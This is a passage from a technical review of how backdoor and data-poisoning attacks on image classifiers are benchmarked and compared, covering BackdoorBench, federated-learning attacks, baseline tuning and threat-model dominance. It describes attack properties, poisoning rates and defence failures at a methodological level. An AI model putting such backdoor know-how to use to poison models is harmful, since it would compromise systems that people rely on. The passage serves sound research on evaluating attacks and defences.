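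$$8 \times (9+1) \times 5 \times 4 \times 5 = 8{,}000$$

evaluations. The networks are PreAct-ResNet18 (a variant of ResNet-18), VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large and DenseNet-161.

By the July 2024 update, Wu and colleagues had expanded the benchmark to 20 attacks and 32 defences. In the journal version, they report 11,492 pairs of attack and defence on four networks and four data sets. A full grid with the five poisoning rates they used in January 2024 would contain 51,200 pairs, so the published results would cover less than a quarter of it.

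Wu and colleagues trained every network in the 2022 version without augmentation or other refinements, so that these would not affect the comparison. Schwarzschild and colleagues did the opposite in their benchmark, also for fairness. Plain training suited some networks much better than others. On clean CIFAR-10 images, PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.90% accuracy and EfficientNet-B3 only 64.69%.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, BadNets, Label-Consistent, ISSBA and WaNet all failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3. Wu and colleagues discuss this as an effect of architecture, but the training may be just as important. The network also learned the ordinary classes badly, and it may have failed to learn the trigger for the same reason. Training EfficientNet-B3 with settings that suit it would test this.

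Wu and colleagues' benchmark leaves out attacks with many steps and hyperparameters, because these are hard to reproduce reliably. The 2022 version includes neither Hidden Trigger nor Sleeper Agent. The benchmark therefore favours attacks that are easy to reproduce, and its best attack may not be the best one published.

The benchmark's higher poisoning rates are a problem for clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-100, Label-Consistent and SIG can poison at most 1% of the training set if their labels stay correct, so they can't reach rates of 5% or 10%. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 10% requires poisoning every image in the target class. This may explain the benchmark's surprising result that fine-tuning on clean images removed some backdoors more easily at 10% than at 5%.

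Wu and colleagues use the Label-Consistent attack to analyse that result. Before the defence, the backdoored network correctly classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images at the 5% poisoning rate and 92% at the 10% rate. They think heavier poisoning made the network fit clean data worse. A more specific explanation is that at 10% the network was trained on no unaltered images of the target class. Misclassifying most images from one class in ten would lower accuracy by about seven percentage points.

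### What the leaderboard can compare

Six of the eight attacks in the 2022 version of BackdoorBench require the attacker only to poison the training data: BadNets, Blended, Label-Consistent, SIG, LF (which uses a smooth, low-frequency trigger) and ISSBA (which BackdoorBench calls "SSBA"). In the other two, WaNet and Input-aware, the attacker also controls training.

Attackers with the same poisoning rate can still have different levels of control. If WaNet scored higher than BadNets at 1%, the reason could be its warped trigger or its control of training. A higher score for BadNets would be more informative, because BadNets does not control training. Differences in ASR among the six data-poisoning attacks are easier to interpret, though these attacks still vary in their labels and trigger strength.

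Some pairings of attack and defence make contradictory assumptions about who trains the network. ABL, one of the nine defences, requires the user to run the training, because it works by isolating images that the network learns suspiciously fast during training. WaNet assumes that the attacker runs it. Wu and colleagues still test the two together. Presumably the defender trains a new network on images that the attacker altered. If so, the attacker no longer controls training, and the score is for a weaker attack than WaNet.

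The leaderboard is more useful to someone who has downloaded a finished model and wants to clean it. That person doesn't know how the attacker made the backdoor, so it helps to know which defences remove both kinds of backdoor.

### Someone still has to rebuild each attack

In a shared benchmark, the organisers adapt old attacks to new settings, so researchers who propose a new attack do not have to. This helps because each old attack has one public version and nobody can weaken a rival in private. But a mistake or a poor setting in the shared code can spread to every paper that uses it. Souri and colleagues may have inherited the one-corner Label-Consistent trigger from Schwarzschild and colleagues in this way.

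Users can also misapply correct code. SCLBD, the group that publishes the BackdoorBench code, warns that its scripts for BadNets, Blended, Label-Consistent, LF and ISSBA only train the network, so users have to prepare the poisoned data separately. Someone who switches to a new network and reruns only the script would train it on the old poisoned data. This is harmless for BadNets but not for Label-Consistent, whose noise depends on the surrogate network used to generate it.

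Researchers can avoid the problem by sharing their poisoned images. To join the leaderboard of Schwarzschild and colleagues, entrants must prepare 100 batches of poisoned images and put them online for anyone to test. The inventors of an attack then adapt it to the benchmark themselves, and others can check the score without rebuilding anything. This doesn't help with older attacks whose inventors never enter, and those are the attacks usually used as baselines.

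### Errors in the code

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent settings and programming errors in research on federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines their updates. A backdoor attacker controls some of the participants. This evidence comes from outside ordinary image classification, but the problem of comparing published attacks is the same.

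In some of these papers, attackers poison a single round, while in others they return at fixed intervals or attack continuously for a period. Papers also differ in how unevenly they divide the classes among participants, and in whether the standard averaging method gives more weight to participants with more data. Dao and colleagues found that attacks that manipulate model updates depend greatly on whether malicious participants share the same data, a choice that is rarely discussed.

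They also list errors in published code:

- Most of the attacks add the trigger after preprocessing the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before.
- The code for an attack called 3DFed miscalculates a distance in the rival defence DeepSight, which makes the defence much worse at detecting the attack.
- Neurotoxin, another attack, uses the same data for training and testing the backdoor.
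- The code for A3FL, an attack with an optimised trigger, lets poisoned inputs range from −2 to 2, although Dao and colleagues state that the inputs must lie between 0 and 1. When they fixed this, the attack became significantly less effective.

The passage on A3FL gives no figure for the loss, and whether the correction is right depends on how the code prepares its images. Many programs subtract a mean near 0.5 from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation near 0.25. Black then becomes about −2 and white about 2, so A3FL's limits would be roughly right. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, the original attack used pixel values that no image can have. Anyone who repairs a baseline should therefore publish the scores before and after the repair, along with the preprocessing.

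### Unequal tuning

Even code without errors can give an old attack a poor score if nobody looks for settings that suit the new network. Suppose two attacks are equally good, and that the ASR of each varies evenly between 60% and 100% depending on its settings. The best of $n$ randomly chosen settings then has an expected ASR of

$$60 + 40\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

per cent. Inventors who try 19 settings for their own attack can expect 98%. If they run the baseline once, they can expect 80%, and the new attack seems to be 18 points better.

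The evidence that baselines are poorly tuned in backdoor research is mostly indirect. In one likely case, researchers reran Sleeper Agent without success and blamed the training hyperparameters. Papers rarely report how many settings their authors tried for each attack, so readers usually can't tell whether a baseline was tuned.

The ISSBA paper is unusual in reporting that Li and colleagues tuned one defence to work as well as possible against their own attack. This makes ISSBA's resistance to that defence more convincing. The paper reports no such tuning for the two adapted clean-label attacks. Tuning could hardly have raised their ASRs, which were already close to 100%, but it might have improved the benign accuracy of the adapted Hidden Trigger attack.

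Bullseye Polytope gains from averaging over several random versions of each surrogate, so Aghakhani and colleagues also tried this on their main rival, Convex Polytope. The averaging made that attack slower without raising its success rate, and they left it out. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the omission didn't put Convex Polytope at a disadvantage.

Stopping early also made their comparison less even. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, they ended both attacks after 1,500 steps to save time, although Convex Polytope normally runs for 4,000. Bullseye Polytope converges faster, so the early stop probably favours it. But an equal limit on computing time would have hurt Convex Polytope far more, because it needed 1,180 minutes for those 1,500 steps, against 15 for the basic version of Bullseye Polytope.

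Abad and colleagues, by contrast, tested defences using the default settings from each one's official code, without any tuning. They consider this the only fair and realistic option, but admit that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Their guidelines recommend either default settings for every method, including the new one, or the same tuning effort for all. Default settings still favour methods developed on data and networks like those in the test.

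### How narrow the usual tests are

The November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how researchers in this field run their tests. It covers 183 papers on defences, mainly from nine leading conferences on AI and security. Its percentages therefore don't describe papers that introduce attacks.

- Over 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full ImageNet. The conclusion of the review has 73% testing *only* on the two small data sets, which is hard to square with its finding that most papers use three data sets.
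- About 58% considered an attacker who knows of the defence and adapts to it.
- Nine papers reported any measure of the attack's stealth.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four networks and three data sets. Several defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor in place or ruining the network. Only Metasift scaled to ImageNet, with an ASR of at most 1% and an accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. Some of the failures may be due to the default settings, so the experiments are stronger evidence that settings don't carry over than that the defences can't work.

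To measure how consistent each defence was, they compared its ASR across data sets. If the ASRs in one experiment are $a_1, \dots, a_m$ with mean $\bar a$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |a_i - \bar a|,$$

averaged over all experiments. Lower values mean more consistent results. Two of the three defences with values near zero, Trap and Replace and I-BAU, reduced accuracy on ImageNet to almost nothing. A network can have a low ASR because it no longer recognises anything, so this score is useful only alongside accuracy.

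*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) examined attacks directly, but in another special setting: systems in which organisations hold different information about the same people. For example, a health centre and a maker of fitness trackers might help an insurer predict risk without showing it their raw data. The attacker is one of the contributors.

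The original papers on these attacks used different networks, optimisers and learning rates, and more than half of the methods studied had no official code. Zhao, Lu and colleagues rebuilt nine attacks in a common setting. On CIFAR-10, where earlier papers had often reported attack success rates (ASRs) above 80%, three of the attacks stayed below 30% (LFBA at 26.33%, BadVFL at 15.49% and VILLAIN at 9.99%). The ranking also changed with the data set. BAEVFL had a higher ASR than LFBA on CIFAR-10 (68.11% against 26.33%) but a lower one on Vehicle, a data set with three classes (33.33% against 95.06%).

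Some of these scores are no better than an attack would get without a trigger. Zhao, Lu and colleagues average ASR over all target classes. If they also count images that already belong to the target class, a trigger with no effect scores exactly $1/K$ on a dataset with $K$ classes. That is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 33.33% on Vehicle, which almost exactly match the scores of VILLAIN and BAEVFL. On NUSWIDE, which has two classes, an ASR of 50% would mean that the attack had failed.

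Zhao, Lu and colleagues attribute the low scores on CIFAR-10 to the common setting, which no longer suits each attack. Faults in the rebuilt attacks could also have lowered the scores. The researchers contacted the original authors when a rebuilt attack didn't match its published performance, which reduces that risk but doesn't rule it out. Running each rebuilt attack in its original setting as well, and reporting both scores, would show how much of the loss comes from the change of setting.

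Chance also affects the reported results. In one run on Vehicle, BAEVFL's ASR fell from 100% to 0% between two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later. A paper that reported only the final epoch could have given an ASR of either 100% or 0%, depending on when training stopped.

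## Designing a comparison across different attacker powers

Researchers can use an adapted baseline to test whether a network easily learns the attack's trigger, whether the attack is a serious threat from a particular kind of attacker, or whether it gets past a particular defence. An adaptation that is harmless for one of these purposes can make the result meaningless for another. Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules, has a similar problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which attack works better rest on success rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

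### Three questions for an adapted baseline

To find out which of two triggers a network learns more easily, researchers can compare the triggers without the rest of each attack. They can change the labels, swap the network and drop preparatory steps, as long as they treat both triggers alike. Zhu and colleagues did this to test whether image-specific triggers are harder to learn than fixed ones. They made three fixed triggers from the noise that ISSBA had added to three images, so the fixed and changing triggers came from the same source. Zeng and colleagues gave every attack that needs a surrogate the victim's own architecture, because a mismatch hurts some attacks more than others. Such tests compare triggers well, but they don't show how dangerous the complete attacks are.

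A comparison of threats has to start from a specific attacker, such as someone who can contribute 100 correctly labelled photographs to a data set but doesn't know the victim's network. Researchers may retune an old attack for this attacker or compute its features at a new layer, since the attacker could do the same. They may not use wrong labels, and they should list any attack that needs them as unavailable rather than score it 0%. They also shouldn't relax the limits to include an attack, because this can produce a version that a real attacker would have little reason to use, such as Hidden Trigger with wrong labels.

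Testing a defence requires working backdoors, so researchers may raise a baseline's ASR by almost any means that doesn't affect what the defence examines. Li and colleagues write that they changed the networks of the two older attacks and dropped the correct-label rule "for fair comparison". That was reasonable for testing SentiNet, which examines test images, but it would not be for a defence that searches the training set for wrong labels or one that fine-tunes the network. The label rule changed how well Grond survived fine-tuning.

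Even then, a backdoor that was weak to begin with can look easy to remove. When Tajalli and colleagues compared stealth with resistance to ten defences, they adjusted statistically for the data set and the pre-defence attack success rate.

### When one attack dominates another

Suppose two attackers have different powers. Write each threat model as a list $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m)$, with one entry for each power, such as control of labels or knowledge of the network, and a larger value for more power. An easier goal, such as redirecting only one source class, counts as extra power. Attack $A$ dominates attack $B$ if, on the same data,

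$$\theta^A_i \le \theta^B_i \ \text{ for every } i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_A(\theta^A) \ge \mathrm{ASR}_B(\theta^B),$$

with benign accuracy at least as high. In words, $A$ does at least as well while assuming no more on any count.

*SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) orders attackers' knowledge in this way for attacks that fool a trained network with a small change to its input. In its scheme, access to the network's class scores dominates access to its predicted labels, because an attacker can work out the label from the scores. Neither the victim's training images nor a collection of unrelated images dominates the other, because an attacker can't derive either from the other.

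Most pairs of backdoor attacks have no order either. The table lists what four attackers need.

| | BadNets | ISSBA | Hidden Trigger | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned images | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Network needed for preparation | None | A trained encoder | The victim's pretrained network | A surrogate, which need not match the victim |
| Images needed | Other classes | Other classes | Target and other classes | Target class and unrelated images |
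| Largest pixel change in training (of 255) | 236 | 83 | 16 | 16 |
| Layers the victim may retrain | All | All | Last only | All |

Only one of the six pairs of attacks can be ordered. ISSBA can't be ordered against any of the other three. It requires control of labels, while Hidden Trigger requires the victim's network and a victim who leaves most of it unchanged, and Narcissus requires images of the target class. BadNets needs no encoder, but ISSBA changes pixels less. Narcissus outscored dirty-label BadNets on CIFAR-10 but doesn't dominate it, because BadNets needs no surrogate model.

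In the remaining pair, Narcissus requires less attacker power than Hidden Trigger only if access to unrelated images is not counted as a power. Leaving it out seems reasonable, since anyone can download such images. But adding a row for the total change to a test image would make even this pair impossible to rank, because Narcissus alters every pixel and Hidden Trigger alters only a patch.

Longer lists of powers make ordered pairs rarer. If attacks differed at random on $m$ powers, with no ties, the chance that one of two attacks assumed less on every count would be

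$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m,$$

or 1 in 16 for five powers. Real attacks often tie, so this is only a rough guide.

### Winning from the weaker position

Zeng and colleagues call it "actually unfair" to compare Narcissus with baselines whose attackers know more. They kept the baselines because no earlier attack had been designed for an attacker with so little knowledge. The comparison favors the baselines, so Narcissus's win is still informative.

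An attacker with a stronger capability than an attack requires can still carry it out, although they may have to adapt the technique (*Threat Modeling for AI*, 2025). Suppose Narcissus reaches 97% with images of the target class, and Label-Consistent reaches 80% with images of every class. Someone with images of every class could use only those of the target class, run Narcissus and get 97%, so the difference in access can't explain Narcissus's higher score. If the scores were reversed, Label-Consistent might be the better method, or it might just have benefited from the extra images.

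When two attacks perform equally well, the result can be good evidence for the one that assumes a less powerful attacker. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2021) surveyed attacks on trained networks and set out a framework for deciding when published success rates can be compared. In one of their examples, the Square attack, which uses only the scores a network outputs, did about as well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as PGD, which requires knowing the network's weights.

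To show dominance, a comparison must also let the baseline use its extra powers. Zeng and colleagues gave the Hidden Trigger attacker images from every class, but allowed only 25 poisoned images and had the victim train the whole network. The low score shows only that Hidden Trigger fails under those limits. Narcissus also scored higher than Hidden Trigger did in settings that suited Hidden Trigger better, so Narcissus may well dominate, but nobody has tested both attacks on the same data with Hidden Trigger at full strength.

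Zeng and colleagues weakened their own attacker further by training the surrogate only on unrelated images, without adjusting it to the target class. Narcissus still reached 85.88% on CIFAR-10, so its lead over the other clean-label attacks doesn't depend on that adjustment.

### A procedure for adapting a baseline

Most of the following steps appear in recent papers on evaluation, though usually not together.

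1. List both threat models side by side, with the number of poisoned images as well as the rate. Tajalli and colleagues recommend stating the threat model and poisoning rate next to BA and ASR.
2. Reproduce the baseline's published result before changing anything. On a set of 20 faces, Zhu and colleagues poisoned 320 of 8,000 images with wrong labels and measured 8.75% for ISSBA on ResNet-18. Li and colleagues had reported over 95% on faces with a poisoning rate of 2%, half as high, although that came to about 600 images. The number of images, the picture size, the training or the code could explain the gap, and a run in the original setting would at least test the code.
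3. Change one assumption at a time and report the score after each change. Zhao, Lu and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to measure how ASR changes as the attacker's prior knowledge gets worse. Zhu and colleagues provide a simple example: they prepared one set of Label-Consistent poison on VGG-16 and trained two networks on it. ASR was 86.99% on VGG-16 and 65.78% on ResNet-18, with almost the same benign accuracy.
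4. Run the new attack in the baseline's setting too, because the ranking may reverse. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured 98.5% for WaNet and 92.9% for Grond on ResNet-18, but 22.12% and 100% on a small vision transformer.
5. Plot ASR against the budget, since a single budget may be one at which both attacks fail or both reach 100%.
6. Repeat the runs over random seeds and class pairs, and report the spread. Abad and colleagues ran each of their defences ten times against one BadNets setting. Accuracy was stable for most of them, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half.
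7. Test each trigger on a clean network as a control.
8. Give the adapted version its own name. Zeng and colleagues write "BadNets-c" and "BadNets-d" for the clean-label and dirty-label versions, and Zhu and colleagues write "ISSBA-C". Li and colleagues list their adapted attacks only by the citation numbers of the original papers, which makes it easy to mistake the new scores for the old attacks' own.

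Changing one assumption at a time can miss effects that appear only when two assumptions change together. For example, training the whole network seems to help Hidden Trigger when labels are wrong and hurt it when they are correct, so researchers should test all four combinations of label rule and training. With five assumptions that each have two settings, changing them one at a time needs 6 versions of the attack. Completing the four combinations for one pair adds one more, while a full grid needs $2^5 = 32$.

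### ISSBA and Hidden Trigger as a two-by-two table

The worked example has two attacks and two label rules. The table gives the published attack success rates (ASRs) for all-to-one attacks and marks those from settings that differ from the ISSBA experiments, which used ResNet-18 and 200 ImageNet classes.

| | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | 99.5% | 0.90% (unmatched: 100 classes, smaller pictures, 400 poisoned images) |
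| Hidden Trigger | 99.8% (poisoning rate not stated) | No matching result; the nearest is 30.7% (unmatched: AlexNet, last layer only, 20 classes) |

Much more than the labels changed in each row of the table, so the apparent drops of 98.6 points for ISSBA and 69.1 for Hidden Trigger can't show that Hidden Trigger copes better with correct labels. ISSBA also failed with wrong labels in the setting where it scored 0.90%.

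The comparison still needs a run of Hidden Trigger as an all-to-one attack with correct labels, on ResNet-18 and the same 200 classes. ISSBA also needs a new correct-label run on these classes. Each class has 500 training images, so the attacker could poison 400, the number Zhu and colleagues used. The wrong-label scores probably come from 10,000 poisoned images, so both attacks also need a wrong-label run with 400. Otherwise, the label rule and the number of poisoned images would still change together.

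ISSBA might fail again with 400 wrongly labelled images, in which case its correct-label score would not measure the effect of labels. Li and colleagues report an ASR above 95% after poisoning 2% of the training set, or 2,000 images. If ISSBA needs about that many, the test needs a data set with larger classes, such as CIFAR-10.

A low score for Hidden Trigger would be ambiguous too, because the attack depends on features that the victim's training may change. Zhu and colleagues, who followed the ISSBA paper's training settings, started from a network pretrained on the full ImageNet. If Li and colleagues did the same, an attacker could compute the collision on that public network, and a low learning rate might leave its features nearly intact. The attack could then do much better than it did against victims who trained from scratch. The experiment should therefore include a second victim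 who retrains only the last layer. If the attack works there but fails when the whole network is retrained, ResNet-18 isn't the cause of the failure.

### Cost, impossible settings and relaxed rules

All this takes time and computing power. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computation for 2,798 successful experiments, or about an hour and a half each, and failed runs took additional time. Rebuilding old attacks is also slow and earns researchers little credit.

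The full procedure takes much less computation for two attacks than for a whole field. The ISSBA comparison tests each attack in three conditions: wrong labels with 10,000 images, wrong labels with 400, and correct labels with 400. With five seeds, that is 30 training runs. Adding five runs for Hidden Trigger in its original setting and five for clean networks brings the total to 40. At an hour and a half each, these would take two and a half days, not counting the second victim or the time to prepare the poison. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results, which would save later researchers from repeating the same runs.

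Some attacks can't run in certain settings. DFBA, which edits a finished network, has no version for the vision transformer that Tajalli and colleagues tested. On the full ImageNet, Abad and colleagues couldn't raise Narcissus's poisoning rate to that of the dirty-label attacks, even by poisoning an entire class. Researchers can't remove these limits by adapting the attack better, and they shouldn't count an impossible run as a failed attack. They can compare attacks where the settings overlap and describe the other results separately.

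*Trust a Few* (2026) describes cryptography research that ranks security protocols by the attackers each one withstands and leaves some pairs unranked. For one protocol, Jacomme and colleagues worked out the strongest attackers it withstands and the weakest that break it. Backdoor researchers could similarly report the weakest attacker for whom an attack still works.

Attacks can also reasonably be compared in a common setting with relaxed rules, such as letting the attacker choose labels freely. Nearly every attack can run there, since an attack that needs less power still works for someone who has more, while strict rules may exclude half of them. The relaxed setting is good enough for some purposes, including the SentiNet test.

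*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga, Geimer and Maurice, 2026) argues that an unfair comparison "may be worse than none at all", because it creates a false sense of superiority. The usual defence of such comparisons is that any comparison is better than none. The paper reviews 83 papers on attacks that steal secrets by observing side effects of a processor's work, such as timing. Of the 52 to which the question of fairness applied, 35 made unfair comparisons, mostly with raw numbers that earlier researchers had obtained on other hardware or under another threat model. The paper recommends that researchers rerun the older attack or state and account for the differences.

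Their objection is strongest when a paper uses the relaxed score to rank threats. When the attacker can set labels freely, BadNets, ISSBA and the adapted Hidden Trigger attack all score above 99%, and a real attacker with that much freedom could choose BadNets. A relaxed comparison is still worth publishing if the paper names the variants and adds one run of each attack in that attack's original setting.
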